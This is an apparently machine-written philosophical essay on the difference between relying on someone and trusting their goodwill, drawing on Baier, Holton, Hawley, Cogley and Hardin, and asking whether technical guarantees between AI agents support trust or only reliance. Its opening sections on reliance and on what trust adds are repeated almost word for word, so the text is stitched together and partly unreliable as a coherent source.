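# Relying on an agent and trusting its goodwill

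## Reliance, trust and technical guarantees: the basic ideas

Trust, in the philosophical sense, is the attitude of someone who leaves something they care about in another's power and expects the other to look after it. Most philosophers treat trust as only one kind of reliance, since people also rely on chairs, trains and the weather. Much of the modern discussion goes back to Annette Baier's 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust*. Baier complained of a "strange silence" about trust in moral philosophy and proposed that to trust someone, as opposed to merely relying on them, is to rely on their goodwill. Others have since distinguished the two differently. The distinction now also applies to software agents that deal with one another, because engineers propose to secure those dealings with cryptography and special hardware, neither of which depends on anyone's goodwill.

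### Reliance

The usual definition of reliance comes from the philosopher Richard Holton, who wrote in 1994 that to rely on something happening is to plan on its happening, or to "work around the supposition that it will". Suppose someone sets an alarm clock for six and goes to bed without asking a friend to call. She relies on the clock simply because she has planned her morning around the supposition that it will ring. She doesn't need to have any feelings about the clock or be certain that it will ring. Even if it is old and failed her once last winter, she relies on it if she makes no other arrangement.

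That last feature of the definition allows trust to be a kind of reliance even though trust involves risk. If people relied only on what they firmly believed would happen, they would not see themselves as taking a risk, and trust could hardly be a kind of reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* explains that many writers avoid this problem by following Holton's view that people can plan on something while knowing it may not happen.

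We can rely in this sense on objects, on other people's habits, and even on people we distrust, since circumstances sometimes force us to depend on such people while keeping them at as safe a distance as we can.

Not everyone accepts that trust is a kind of reliance. According to *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance*, we rely on something when relying looks worthwhile. A walker who finds only one bridge across a river as night comes on has a good reason to rely on it, whatever she thinks of its timbers. Trust does not seem to be based on reasons of this kind. If someone offered the walker money to trust a stranger, she would have a reason to wish that she trusted him, and perhaps to act as if she did, but she would be no nearer to trusting him. The article argues that reliance consists in action, while trust is a belief held from the standpoint we take towards people we regard as responsible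 for what they do. Trust would then be a reason for relying on someone, not a kind of reliance. On either view a person can rely without trusting, which is the possibility that matters for guarantees.

### What trust adds

Nearly all accounts also agree that the person who trusts must be vulnerable to the other, count on the other's competence, and have some expectation about the other's willingness.

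Vulnerability means at least that the other party might not do what one depends on them to do. Baier argues that people accept this because nobody can create or look after everything they value alone. Health, reputation, children, conversation and political life all need other people's help, and anyone in a good position to care for these things can also damage them. A parent who hires a nurse, for example, cannot have the child cared for without also giving the nurse the chance to harm the child. Most accounts add that trust exposes us to betrayal, whereas relying on an alarm clock exposes us only to disappointment.

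The competence condition is the least disputed. I do not trust a friend to take out my appendix, however fond of me he is. Competence can also include moral skill. The philosopher Karen Jones pointed out in 1996 that someone we trust to be honest or caring has to know what honesty or care involves.

Accounts of trust differ over the trusted person's willingness to act as hoped. Some theorists ask only how likely the person is to be motivated to do so. Jones calls these "risk-assessment views". On such views, I trust you when I judge that the risk of relying on you is low, whether you act from affection or from fear of the police. The common complaint is that they don't distinguish trust from mere reliance, because I can judge the risk of relying on my alarm clock in the same way. Other theorists hold that the person's reason for acting matters, but disagree about which reason it should be.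 For Baier, it is goodwill. In *Trust*, her 1991 Tanner Lectures, she held that belief in the goodwill and competence of others makes us willing to remain within their power and to leave matters that concern us to their discretion. A further group of theorists sets motives aside and looks to what the person who trusts is entitled to expect. Katherine Hawley, who belongs to that group, described trust in 2014 as reliance "plus some extra factor", and the philosophical dispute is largely about what that factor is.

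It is also unclear how firm the expectation has to be. Parents sometimes lend the family car to a teenager they suspect may well misuse it, hoping that being relied on will in time make the teenager more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. If it is real trust, then one can trust someone without believing that they will do what they are relied on to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives a contrasting case, in which you lend £100 to a relative with a terrible record of repaying debts and hope warmly that this time will be different. Most of us would call that wishful thinking, and a theory on which trust includes belief can explain why, since you do not believe that the relative will repay you. Theories that replace belief with optimism, such as Jones's early one, handle the teenager case well but have more trouble with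 the relative. Neither example settles the matter. For most purposes it is enough to say that trust normally comes with an expectation that the other is both able and willing, with exceptions in unusual cases.

Paul Faulkner uses the word "trust" more broadly, distinguishing predictive from affective trust. Predictive trust is reliance together with a belief that the other person will do the thing. In affective trust, one also believes that the other ought to prove dependable and will do so for that reason. Faulkner counts both as trust but holds that only affective trust can be betrayed. People who talk of trusting a bridge or a piece of software are probably using the predictive sense. This broader usage preserves the distinction between reliance and trust as a distinction between two kinds of trust.

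### Trusting someone with something

People rarely trust one another without limit. I may trust my neighbour to water the plants while I am away but not to look after my daughter. Philosophers therefore usually describe trust as a three-place relation, "A trusts B to do X". Baier preferred "A trusts B with valued thing C". Her version shows that trusting someone involves handing over the care of something, as well as expecting an act. It also shows how a well-meaning person can fall short. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because she thinks it would look better has been untrustworthy as a babysitter, however kindly she meant it, because nobody had left the decoration of the house to her.

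We also say that A trusts B, without specifying what A trusts B to do. On the majority view, this two-place trust derives from the three-place kind, because A comes to trust B generally after B has done what A trusted them to do on enough particular matters. Hawley explicitly reduces general trust to relying on someone to fulfil whatever commitments they have.

The majority view faces two objections. Faulkner's relies on Baier's own requirement that a theory of trust should not credit the person who trusts with concepts that a small child lacks. An infant's trust in its mother seems to be plain confidence in her, with no thought of any task, so if infants trust, two-place trust looks like the more basic form. Jacopo Domenicucci and Holton object by analogy. Hardly anyone would analyse Antony's love for Cleopatra as love of her for some particular thing, and they suggest that trust may be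 like love and friendship in this respect. A defender of the majority view can reply that trust is unlike love here, and can point to a reduction such as Hawley's as proof that the derivation works. The infant is the harder case, I think for any theory, because a reduction that mentions commitments credits the child with a good deal of conceptual understanding.

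## Reliance, trust and technical guarantees: the basic ideas

Trust, as philosophers use the word, is the attitude of someone who leaves something they care about in another's power and expects the other to look after it. Most philosophers treat trust as only one kind of reliance, since people also rely on chairs, trains and the weather. Much of the modern discussion goes back to Annette Baier's 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust*, in which she complained of a "strange silence" about trust in moral philosophy. She proposed that trusting someone, as opposed to merely relying on them, means relying on their goodwill. Other philosophers have since drawn the distinction differently. It has recently become useful in a new area because engineers now build software agents that deal with one another, and propose to secure those dealings with cryptography and special hardware, which work regardless of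 anyone's goodwill.

### Reliance

A widely used definition of reliance comes from the philosopher Richard Holton, who wrote in 1994 that to rely on something happening is to plan on its happening, to "work around the supposition that it will". Someone who sets an alarm clock for six and does not ask a friend to telephone as well is relying on the clock, because she has planned her morning around the supposition that it will ring. She does not need to have feelings about the clock or be certain that it will ring. Even if it is old and has failed her before, she relies on it if she makes no other arrangement.

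This last feature of the definition answers an objection to treating trust as a kind of reliance. If people relied only on what they firmly believed would happen, they would see no risk in relying, but trust plainly involves risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains that many writers avoid this difficulty by following Holton, for whom a person can plan on something while knowing that it may not happen.

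Reliance in this sense requires little. We can rely on objects, on other people's habits, and even on people we distrust, since circumstances sometimes force us to depend on them while keeping them at as safe a distance as we can.

Not everyone accepts that trust is a kind of reliance. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* argues that people rely on something when relying looks worthwhile. A walker with only one bridge across the river and night coming on has a good reason to rely on the bridge, even if she doubts its timbers. Trust does not seem to respond to reasons of that sort. If someone offered her money to trust a stranger, she would have a reason to act as if she trusted him, but she would be no nearer to trusting him. The article concludes that reliance consists in action, while trust consists in a belief, held from the standpoint we take towards people we regard as responsible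 for what they do. Trust would then be a ground for relying on someone rather than a kind of reliance. On either view a person can rely without trusting, which is the possibility that matters for guarantees.

### What trust adds

Nearly all accounts also agree that a person who trusts another must be vulnerable to them, count on their competence, and have some expectation about their willingness.

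Vulnerability means at least that the other person might not do what one is depending on them to do. Baier argues that people accept this because nobody can create or look after everything they value alone. They need other people's help with things such as health, reputation, children, conversation and political life. People who are well placed to care for these things can also damage them. For example, a parent cannot have a nurse care for a child without also giving the nurse the chance to harm the child. Most accounts add that trust exposes people to betrayal, whereas relying on an alarm clock exposes them only to disappointment.

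The competence condition is the least disputed. People have no reason to trust a friend to take out their appendix just because he is fond of them. Competence can also include moral skill. The philosopher Karen Jones pointed out in 1996 that someone trusted to be honest or caring may need to know what honesty or care involves.

Accounts of trust differ over the condition that the trusted person be willing to act as hoped. Some theorists ask only how likely that person is to be motivated to do so. On these accounts, which Jones calls "risk-assessment views", to trust is to judge that the risk of relying is low, whether the other person acts from affection or from fear of the police. Critics object that such views fail to distinguish trust from mere reliance, because the owner of an alarm clock can weigh the risk of relying on it in much the same way. Other theorists think the trusted person's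 reason for acting matters, but disagree about which reason it should be. Baier thinks it should be goodwill. In *Trust*, her 1991 Tanner Lectures, she connected goodwill to the other conditions by saying that belief in the goodwill and competence of others makes people willing to remain within their power and to leave matters of concern to their discretion. A further group of theorists sets motives aside and considers what the person who trusts can rightly expect. Katherine Hawley, one of this group, described trust in 2014 as reliance "plus some extra factor", and the philosophical dispute is largely about what that factor is.

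It is also unclear how firm the expectation has to be. Parents sometimes lend the family car to a teenager they suspect may well misuse it, hoping that their trust will in time make the teenager more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. If it is real trust, then one can trust people without believing that they will do what they are trusted to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes a case that suggests trust does require belief. A woman lends £100 to a relative with a terrible record of repaying debts, hoping that this time will be different. Most people would call that wishful thinking rather than trust, and a theory on which trust includes a belief explains why, since she does not believe that she will be repaid. Theories that replace belief with optimism, as Jones's early one did, explain the teenager case well but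 the relative case less well. Neither example settles the matter. Perhaps the most one can say is that trust normally comes with an expectation that the other person is both able and willing.

The word "trust" can also be used more broadly. The philosopher Paul Faulkner distinguishes predictive trust, which is relying on someone and believing they will do the thing, from affective trust, in which one also holds that they ought to prove dependable and will do so for that reason. He counts both as trust, but holds that only affective trust can be betrayed. People who talk of trusting a bridge or a piece of software probably mean predictive trust. The earlier distinction between reliance and trust remains in this broader usage, as a distinction between two kinds of trust.

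### Trusting someone with something

People rarely trust one another without limit. A man may trust his neighbour to water the plants but not to look after his daughter. For this reason philosophers usually describe trust as a three-place relation, "A trusts B to do X". Baier preferred "A trusts B with valued thing C", which brings out that the person who trusts hands over the care of something as well as expecting an act. Her version also shows how a well-meaning person can fall short. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because she thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way as a babysitter, however kindly she meant it, because nobody had left the decoration of the house to her.

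People also say that A trusts B without specifying what A trusts B to do. The majority view is that this two-place trust derives from the three-place kind. A comes to trust B generally after B has done what A trusted them to do in enough particular cases. Hawley explicitly reduces general trust to relying on someone to fulfil whatever commitments they may have.

Faulkner objects by appealing to Baier's own requirement that a theory of trust should not demand concepts or abilities that a small child lacks. An infant's trust in its mother seems to be plain confidence in her, with no thought of any task, so two-place trust looks like the more basic form. Domenicucci and Holton compare trust to love and friendship. Hardly anyone would analyse Antony's love for Cleopatra as love of her for some particular thing, they argue, and trust may be similar. A defender of the majority view can reply that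 trust differs from love in this respect, and can cite Hawley's reduction as evidence that the derivation works. The infant's trust is harder to explain this way, because a reduction that mentions commitments attributes a lot of understanding to the child.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person who is, or might be, trusted. Either can exist without the other, since swindlers are sometimes trusted and honest strangers often are not.

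The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates trust that is justified, for instance by good evidence, from trust that is well-grounded, which means that the person is in fact trustworthy. An employer who relies on a bookkeeper with a spotless record has justified trust even if the bookkeeper has been embezzling for years. Trust can also succeed by luck, when someone does what they were trusted to do although the person trusting them had every reason to expect to be cheated. J. Adam Carter, who models trust on skilled performance, compares this to an arrow that hits the target because a gust of wind carried it there. For Carter, the best trust succeeds because the person who gives it is good at telling whom to trust. His standard is therefore relevant wherever it is difficult to assess others.

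Trustworthiness has a thin and a thick sense. In the thin sense, B is trustworthy for A if and only if A can trust B. Nancy Nyquist Potter calls this specific trustworthiness and contrasts it with full trustworthiness, a character trait that a person shows towards everyone. Jones objects that if trustworthiness were a virtue, untrustworthiness would be a vice, and nobody can have a duty to display a vice. Yet when two people count on someone to do incompatible things, being trustworthy to one requires being untrustworthy to the other. Potter could answer that such a person is untrustworthy only in the specific sense, or disappoints someone's trust without being untrustworthy at all. This reply seems fair, but it implies that breaking trust once is weak evidence about a person's character, and presumably so is keeping it once.

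Distrust is also not just the absence of trust. A manager can choose not to rely on a colleague because she is busy, without distrusting her. Someone who knows nothing about a stranger may neither trust nor distrust him.

### Monitoring

A person who is vulnerable to another can try to reduce the risk by watching them or restricting what they can do. Many philosophers hold that past a certain point this displaces trust. The economist Partha Dasgupta associated trust with situations where one has to act before one can monitor what others do, but one can also trust by choosing not to monitor out of respect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who trusts a driver to go straight home after work and then secretly follows the car the whole way. By the end of the journey, the follower does not seem to be trusting the driver. Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that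 may not survive an inspection of its roots, even when the roots were healthy beforehand.

People tend to confuse two claims here. The conceptual claim is that someone who keeps close watch does not trust while watching, which would hold even if the driver never noticed the car behind. The causal claim, which Baier's image of the plant suggests, is that watching destroys trust that existed before. Reflection on cases can support the conceptual claim, but the causal claim needs evidence about how people actually respond.

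Nobody has said exactly where the threshold lies. A glance at the clock when the driver comes in presumably does no harm. Carter argues that some precautions leave trust intact however thorough they are. Parents who lend a teenager the car and buy extra insurance still trust the teenager, while parents who tail the car do not. Insurance limits the damage if something goes wrong, whereas tailing is meant to make that less likely. Insurance also leaves the teenager as free as before, which may explain the first difference. Baier and Dasgupta hold that people who trust someone must be content to leave that person some freedom of action, and close supervision takes that freedom away.

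### AI agents and guarantees

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a task over several steps and can act through tools such as a web browser or a payment account. A technical guarantee is a cryptographic or hardware mechanism that proves a specific fact about the other party in a dealing or makes a specific act impossible or costly.

Suppose a small manufacturer's agent orders parts from a supplier's agent. One guarantee might prove which program the supplier's agent is running, and another might hold back the payment until the parts arrive. With these in place, the manufacturer's agent can plan on delivery, which is reliance in Holton's sense, but it may still have no reason to trust the supplier's agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust opens with the thought that if something guaranteed that others would pull through,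 nobody would need to trust them. But a guarantee covers only what someone thought to specify. The manufacturer may also want the supplier's agent to mention that a cheaper part would do, or to act sensibly when a shipment goes astray in an unforeseen way. When people deal with one another, they ordinarily look to trust for such things.

The first question is whether technical guarantees secure only reliance or can also support trust. The second is whether anything is lost if one agent cannot assess another's goodwill. That question also raises a doubt about whether an AI agent could have goodwill at all. Jones wrote in 1996 that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", while machinery can merely be relied on. Her examples of agents other than individual people were firms and government bodies. An AI agent is machinery that acts, so it does not fit easily into either category.

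Both answers depend on what trust is, so the accounts of trust have to come first. If trusting is only judging a risk to be low, then a guarantee that lowers the risk is as good a reason for trust as any other, and an agent that can check its guarantees doesn't need to ask about goodwill. If Baier is right, goodwill is the one motive that matters, and a mechanism that works whatever the counterpart's motives are gives no evidence of it. If trust instead depends on what the counterpart has committed itself to do, as Hawley thinks, motives may not matter, and the question becomes whether an AI agent can have commitments.

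## Baier, 1986: trust as reliance on another's goodwill

Baier's 1986 paper distinguishes trust from reliance with the example of a shop where someone has deliberately poisoned some of the food. Local people may have nowhere else to buy food, so they keep shopping there, but with suspicion and anxiety. They still rely on the shop, since they plan their meals around what it sells. They may also rely on newly appointed security guards to frighten off the next poisoner. But they no longer trust the strangers who have access to the shelves. "We can still rely where we no longer trust", she writes. If reliance can outlast trust, trust must involve something more than reliance.

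Baier suggests that trusting someone means relying on their goodwill towards oneself. Before the poisoning, customers assumed that the people around them did not wish them harm. Afterwards they relied on those people's fear of the guards, but someone can fear a guard and still want to poison the food. Habit and anger can also make people predictable without ruling out ill will. A comedian who relies on how audiences react and a blackmailer who relies on his victim's dread both depend on other people's psychology without trusting those people.

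Most ordinary dealings involve a mixture. The customers can rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him take precautions, and they can also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as this does not get in the way of his profits. (Russell Hardin later built a rival account of trust on interests of this kind.)

### Betrayal and disappointment

Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that, as the story goes, his neighbours set their clocks by his daily walk. Baier notes that if Kant had slept in one day, his neighbours might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. In her account, someone who trusts, by contrast, can be betrayed, or at least let down. The milder phrase matters because much everyday trust concerns small things, and "betrayal" is a strong word for a stranger giving a tourist false directions.

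Faulkner gives a similar example in *Testimony and Trust*. A man arrives at work without his keys and counts on a colleague to let him in, because she always comes in early. If she is late that morning, he will be annoyed, but he cannot reasonably feel betrayed, because he had only predicted that she would be there.

Baier has to explain these cases by saying that the neighbours were not counting on any concern Kant had for them. He kept regular hours for his own reasons, so a late morning would have shown nothing about his attitude to them. When a friend forgets to collect someone from hospital, however, the lapse may well show how much the friend cares. Baier cannot explain the cases by saying that Kant and the colleague did not know anyone was counting on them, because she thinks people can trust others who are unaware of it, and can even trust without being aware of it themselves.

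From these examples, Baier first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of goodwill. Her standard for reasonable trust is fairly undemanding and requires good grounds for confidence in the other's goodwill, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. People who fall asleep on a train usually know nothing about the passenger opposite, but their trust can still be reasonable by this standard.

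### Discretion

The first definition leaves out what the trusted person does, so Baier then describes trust as letting others take care of something one cares about, with some discretion over how they do so.

A reader for the journal that published the paper doubted that trust always involves discretion. Suppose a parent sends a child to post an important letter at the mailbox on the corner. The child seems to have nothing to decide. Baier replied that something unexpected can always happen. In Washington on Inauguration Day, for instance, officials had sealed the mailboxes as a security precaution. A child who finds the box sealed should bring the letter home rather than leave it on the ledge or wander off to look for another box. The parent gave no instructions for this and was trusting the child to do the sensible thing. If even this errand calls for discretion, it is hard to think of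 one that doesn't, because nobody can foresee everything that might go wrong.

Baier uses the example of mailmen to show what people gain by leaving others some discretion. We normally expect mailmen not to read the mail, even postcards. But in Greek villages and small Austrian towns, Baier's mailmen told her the news in her mail as they handed it over. Because they knew her plans, they also knew when and where she had moved, and they brought her mail to the new address without being asked. They could not have done this if they had kept strictly to the rules, though taking such an interest in people's affairs also put them in a good position to blackmail people.

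A trusted person's discretion has limits, and good intentions do not excuse exceeding them, as with the babysitter who paints the nursery purple. In another example, a reader in lonely library stacks trusts the few strangers there with her safety. If a stranger shoves her out of the way of falling books, she will be grateful, even if the shove hurts. If he instead seizes her from behind and explains, apparently sincerely, that he wanted to teach her to be more careful, she will ask what business it was of his. She had trusted the strangers with her peace and safety at that moment, not with her long-term education. For Baier, then, the trusted person needs both goodwill and an understanding of what the other has entrusted to them.

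People leave decisions to a surgeon or a plumber because they don't know what should be done, which also makes it hard for them to judge whether it was done well. A surgeon who has been negligent, or has deliberately acted against the patient's interests, can claim to have made an honest judgment. If the patient believes this, the surgeon keeps the patient's trust and can do further harm. Baier regards this exposure to disguised ill will, and to harm one has not yet noticed, as the special vulnerability of trust. People could avoid it by leaving the other person nothing to decide, but they would then lose the benefit of that person's discretion.

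The more discretion a person gives another, the harder it is to tell whether a bad result came from ill will, incompetence or bad luck. Baier concludes that lasting trust depends on tact and a readiness to forgive on both sides. A relationship can break down quickly when one party forgives nothing and the other resents all criticism.

Baier returns to discretion in her Tanner lectures, where she separates trustworthiness from mechanical dependability. In her example, a man gives his bank a standing order to send a woman the same flowers every birthday. She can count on the flowers unless the bank collapses, but she could only say with irony that she trusts him to remember. The order frees him from having to think about her, whereas looking after another person's good takes continual judgment.

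In the lectures, Baier also discusses a story by John Updike in which a father coaxes his three-year-old son, Harold, to jump into the deep end of a swimming pool. The father fails to catch him, and Harold goes under before his father pulls him out. Harold's mother then slaps the father. Harold grows up trusting his father and distrusting his mother. In one way the mother is the more dependable parent, since anyone who endangers her child can expect her anger, but Baier finds Harold's attitude understandable. His father misjudged what the two of them could manage, but he acted out of affection, and people can remedy incompetence more easily than ill will. The story shows that people can tell well-meant failure from reliable behaviour and sometimes prefer to trust the person who failed, though it cannot show that Harold was wise to do so.

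### Contracts as a limit case

Contracts seem to let people trust strangers without knowing anything about their goodwill. Baier approaches contracts through a puzzle about whether people can choose to trust. Adults cannot decide to trust someone just because that person says "Trust me!" They either trust the speaker already or want to know why they should. Yet people accept promises whenever they choose, and seem to start trusting at will when they do.

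Baier takes her explanation from David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, who treated promising as a social invention. Someone who makes a promise accepts the penalty of not being trusted again if he breaks it. This penalty lets one person count on a service from another who has no real kindness towards him. Contracts work similarly, with legal damages as a further penalty.

Baier credits contracts with making expectations explicit and providing security. A contract sets out what each party will do, what it will get in return, and what it can claim if the other fails. These explicit terms make it fairly easy to establish a breach and settle on a penalty, so strangers who are suspicious of one another and dislike risk can make exchanges that stretch over time, with very little vulnerability on either side. An infant is at the other extreme, since it depends on its parents for everything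 and cannot enforce anything. Baier therefore treats trust between parties to a contract as a limit case, "in which fewer risks are taken, for the sake of lesser goods".

The goods are lesser because a contract can secure only what the parties can describe in advance. It can secure a delivery of timber on a certain date, but not a good upbringing, because parents must keep deciding what the child needs and nobody could write those decisions down beforehand.

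Baier thinks that relying on a promise, though a limit case of trust, still involves some goodwill and discretion. In *The Merchant of Venice*, Shylock insists on the pound of flesh that his bond allows him. He breaks no agreement, but he ignores the unwritten exceptions that people generally understand, so he cannot be trusted with a promise. Baier also imagines a friend who has promised to help her move house. He arrives and says he has left his suddenly ill mother to look after herself because he could not break his promise. Baier would accept no further promises from him. A trustworthy person knows when to keep a promise, when to break one, and when to release someone else from theirs.

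Baier's main example of what a contract leaves out is a plumber. When her drains are clogged, the municipal drainage authority sends a man whom she lets into her basement. She has no contract with him and knows little about his contract with his employer. She trusts him to do whatever is necessary and safe, taking his skill and his lack of ill will for granted. If he planted explosives over a private grudge, she might sue him, but not for breach of contract. A contract of her own would not have helped much, because people can provide only for contingencies that occur to them, and nobody thinks to add a clause against explosives before encountering a plumber who plants them. She also could not list the permitted ways of clearing a drain without being a competent plumber herself.

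The criminal law forbids explosives, so the householder can rely on the plumber's fear of prison to keep him from using them, much as the shop's customers rely on a poisoner's fear of the guards. This reasoning is less convincing for the rest of the job, because a plumber who dislikes his customer can choose a method that will clear the drain today and crack the pipe next winter, and no court is likely to hear of it.

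Baier notes in a footnote that franchise contracts are often vague about what the franchisee must do, and that the trademark owner seldom terminates one as a result. The economist Peter Murrell linked this restraint to the long life of such contracts and to the advantage the owner gains from keeping the franchisees' trust. Baier treats franchises as an exception that highlights how explicit standard contracts are. But franchises might equally suggest that contracts vary in explicitness, and that trust between the parties is minimal only where the terms are detailed.

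More broadly, Baier complains that moral philosophers have modeled trust in general on contracts. Contracts suit adults who are roughly equal in power and can enforce the rules against one another. For most of history, slaves, young children and married women could make few contracts or none, although others depended on them and they depended on others. Contracts also require some earlier trust. People had to trust friends and family, and to risk simple exchanges such as barter, before they could accept a stranger's promise to do something next month.

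### When a trust relationship is morally decent

Trust can serve bad ends. Baier remarks in the Tanner lectures that the members of a death squad may be entirely trustworthy towards one another. In the 1986 paper she proposes a test of whether a trust relationship is morally decent, and develops it using the example of an old-fashioned marriage in which the husband leaves the children's upbringing to his wife.

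The husband's trust in his wife is sensible as long as both want the children to do well, even if they disagree about the means. But she may come to want something different for the children and carry on as before, partly because he could deprive her of money and of the children. If she still has some sympathy with his aims, he can go on trusting her to some extent. If he concludes that only fear keeps her to her duties, he no longer trusts her and is relying on a threat. It would then be prudent to leave her almost no discretion, because she could use any decision left to her to work against him unseen. Baier holds that as long as he gives her any discretion, he must trust her and cannot rely on her fear alone. This argument ties discretion to goodwill because threats work on conduct that someone can observe and punish, while discretion covers conduct that is hard to check.

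Baier's test is that a decent trust relationship must not depend on successful threats against the trusted person, or on that person's success in hiding breaches of trust. She then generalises the test so that each party should be able to learn what the other is relying on without that knowledge weakening what is relied on. Love, concern for a common good and professional pride usually pass. A mother who finds out that her husband counts on her love for the children is unlikely to love them less. Fear, ignorance and gullibility usually fail. If she finds out that he counts on her being too timid to object, she has a reason to become less timid.

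One reader objected that this indirectly reintroduces the contract, since it must be possible to state everything. Baier answered that the two parties need not spell out the services they expect from each other. The only requirement is that the motives they rely on would not weaken if known.

Baier admits that her test has several weaknesses. People accept some reliance on fear, as when citizens count on the police to deter crime. A very bad relationship could pass the test if one person has so little pride that she does not mind others exploiting her weakness. The test considers two people at a time, although their wider relationships affect what each can safely do, and it helps little with brief encounters such as the one in the library. Applying it may also damage sound trust, so Baier advises using it only where some distrust already exists. Still, it gives a reason to care about motives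 even when behaviour is satisfactory. A wife who obeys from fear may raise the children for years in the same way as a wife who shares her husband's aims.

### The confidence trickster

If trust is reliance on goodwill, then anyone who relies on another person's goodwill trusts that person. In 1994 Holton pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. For example, a trickster who asks a kind woman for money to pay for an invented operation is counting on her kindness. The comedian and the blackmailer do not raise this problem, because they rely on laughter and dread rather than goodwill.

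Cogley, in *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, gives a version based on Bernie Madoff, who ran a fraud in which he paid earlier investors with later investors' money. Madoff tells a potential victim that he has nearly all the capital for a splendid investment and needs her money to complete it. He expects her to be moved by the thought that he is counting on her, and he may be right. If she turns him down, he will probably be disappointed and look for someone else, but it would be absurd for him to complain that she had betrayed him. So by Baier's own contrast between betrayal and disappointment, he was only relying on her. The example is also meant to challenge Jones's account, which adds to goodwill the expectation that the other person will be moved by being counted on.

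Cogley's solution starts from the feeling of betrayal, which he thinks philosophers had used as a sign of trust without examining it. People who feel betrayed may be angry, sad or disgusted, as may people who are merely disappointed, but he argues that those who feel betrayed also believe the other person has violated an important relationship. Friends, partners, parents and children not only expect goodwill from one another but also think they are owed it. Someone whose friend has treated her badly can protest, "Aren't we friends?", because friendship gives her a claim to goodwill.

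Cogley therefore holds that trusting someone involves two beliefs. The first is that their goodwill and competence will govern their dealings with us in some area, because they will be favourably moved towards us. The second is that our relationship with them entitles us to that goodwill. Madoff may hold the first belief, but he knows that his pretended friendship gives him no claim to his victim's goodwill, so he does not trust her. A wife whose husband has been unfaithful may know that he owes her his goodwill but doubt that he will show it, and to that extent she does not trust him either.

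The second belief need not be true. Cogley describes a man who cheats on his partner while trusting the partner to be faithful. He has no right to that fidelity but believes he does, so he trusts his partner, though unreasonably. It seems to follow, oddly, that a swindler vain enough to think his victims owed him their kindness would trust them too.

A more serious difficulty is that Cogley's account may exclude some of what Baier counted as trust. Baier thought people trust strangers on trains, and even enemies who have seen a white flag. Cogley says that a customer whose drycleaner tears her shirt probably feels angry and disappointed rather than betrayed, so she was not trusting in the relevant sense unless the two had become friendly over the years. He leaves open which relationships carry an entitlement to goodwill, and a doctor's relationship with a patient may be one of them. But he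 also says that trust is more selective than the ordinary expectation that people will treat us decently. The more firmly he holds to this, the less he can account for the passing trust between strangers that Baier wanted to explain.

Baier's fuller analysis may already imply that many tricksters do not trust their victims. On that analysis, a person who trusts someone lets her look after something he cares about, with some discretion over how to do it. Madoff relies on his victim's goodwill, but he only wants her to transfer her money and puts nothing of his own in her care. This answer would not cover every fraud, because a swindler might leave a real deposit with his victim to win her confidence, counting on her honesty to keep it safe. But it is not obviously wrong to say that he trusts her with the deposit, even while he plans to rob her of much more.

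### Professionals and strangers

The trickster shows that reliance on goodwill is not enough for trust. In 2002, the philosopher Onora O'Neill questioned whether trust requires goodwill at all, arguing that people can trust others without presuming that they have any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that this is arguably what happens when people trust strangers. The same can happen with professionals, as when a patient knows that her surgeon finds her tiresome and still trusts him to operate with care.

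The goodwill that Baier thinks trust needs does not have to include liking or affection. If it did, the surgeon would be a clear counterexample. In the 1986 paper she speaks of relying on another's goodwill, "perhaps minimal good will", and her shopkeeper has to want his customers unharmed only as long as this does not reduce his profits. Strangers can easily meet this condition. The reader in the library assumes that the people near her would rather she came to no harm, but she need not assume they would go out of their way for her.

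Goodwill may also be directed at what someone entrusts rather than at the person who entrusts it. For example, a surgeon may dislike his patient but care a good deal about her recovery. On this reading, he has the goodwill that trust requires, so she can trust him with her health, though not with her feelings.

The hardest case is a surgeon who cares about neither the patient nor her recovery but operates carefully out of professional pride. Baier's paper can be read either way on whether relying on him counts as trust. When she first distinguishes trust from reliance, she sets aside motives that are not directed at the person who relies, and professional pride looks like one of these. But in her moral test, she lists professional pride beside love as something that people in a trust relationship may decently rely on. She also says that a child can have good reason to be confident in parents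 who look after her out of pride or a wish to perpetuate the family name.

Baier could say that the patient merely relies on the proud surgeon. Many patients would find this surprising, and they might well feel let down if he were careless during the operation. Or she could widen goodwill to include conscientiousness. Jones did this for a time, but later concluded that so broad a term means only that the trusted person has some positive motive. The closing pages of the 1986 paper describe trust without mentioning goodwill, as reliance on others' competence and their willingness to look after the things one has put in their care. This description covers the proud surgeon, but it could also cover a surgeon motivated only by fear of a lawsuit, and Baier began by denying that relying on someone's fear is trust.

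## Hardin, 1990s to 2005: trust as a judgment about the other's interests

Baier listed selfishness among the motives that people can rely on without trusting anyone. The political scientist Russell Hardin, who wrote about trust from the early 1990s, thought that one kind of self-interest underlies much ordinary trust. In *Trust and Trustworthiness*, Hardin (2002) describes someone who values "the continuation of our relationship", so taking my interests seriously in some matter serves her own. Hardin says that she encapsulates my interests in hers, and that I trust her when I think she does.

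### Encapsulated interest

Suppose a farmer and her neighbour have lent each other machinery for years. He borrows her baler and returns it in good order before she needs it, because he wants to borrow it again next summer. Her interest in having a working baler has become one of his interests too, because he wants to maintain the relationship. If she understands this, then on Hardin's account she trusts him with the baler, whether or not she thinks he is kind.

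People's interests can also coincide without encapsulation. Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, gives the example of driving on the right, a convention that everyone follows out of self-interest. An oncoming driver keeps to his side of the road because he does not want to crash. This suits everyone coming the other way, but he would do it even if he had never thought about them, and he does not expect to meet them again. The borrower, by contrast, cares about the baler's condition only because its owner does.

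According to Faulkner (2017), in *The Problem of Trust*, Hardin held that Kant's neighbours could trust him to take his walk only if he had their interests at heart in deciding to take it. They could predict the walk even if he did not. Hardin therefore separates trust from reliance, and he agrees with Baier about Kant, though for a different reason.

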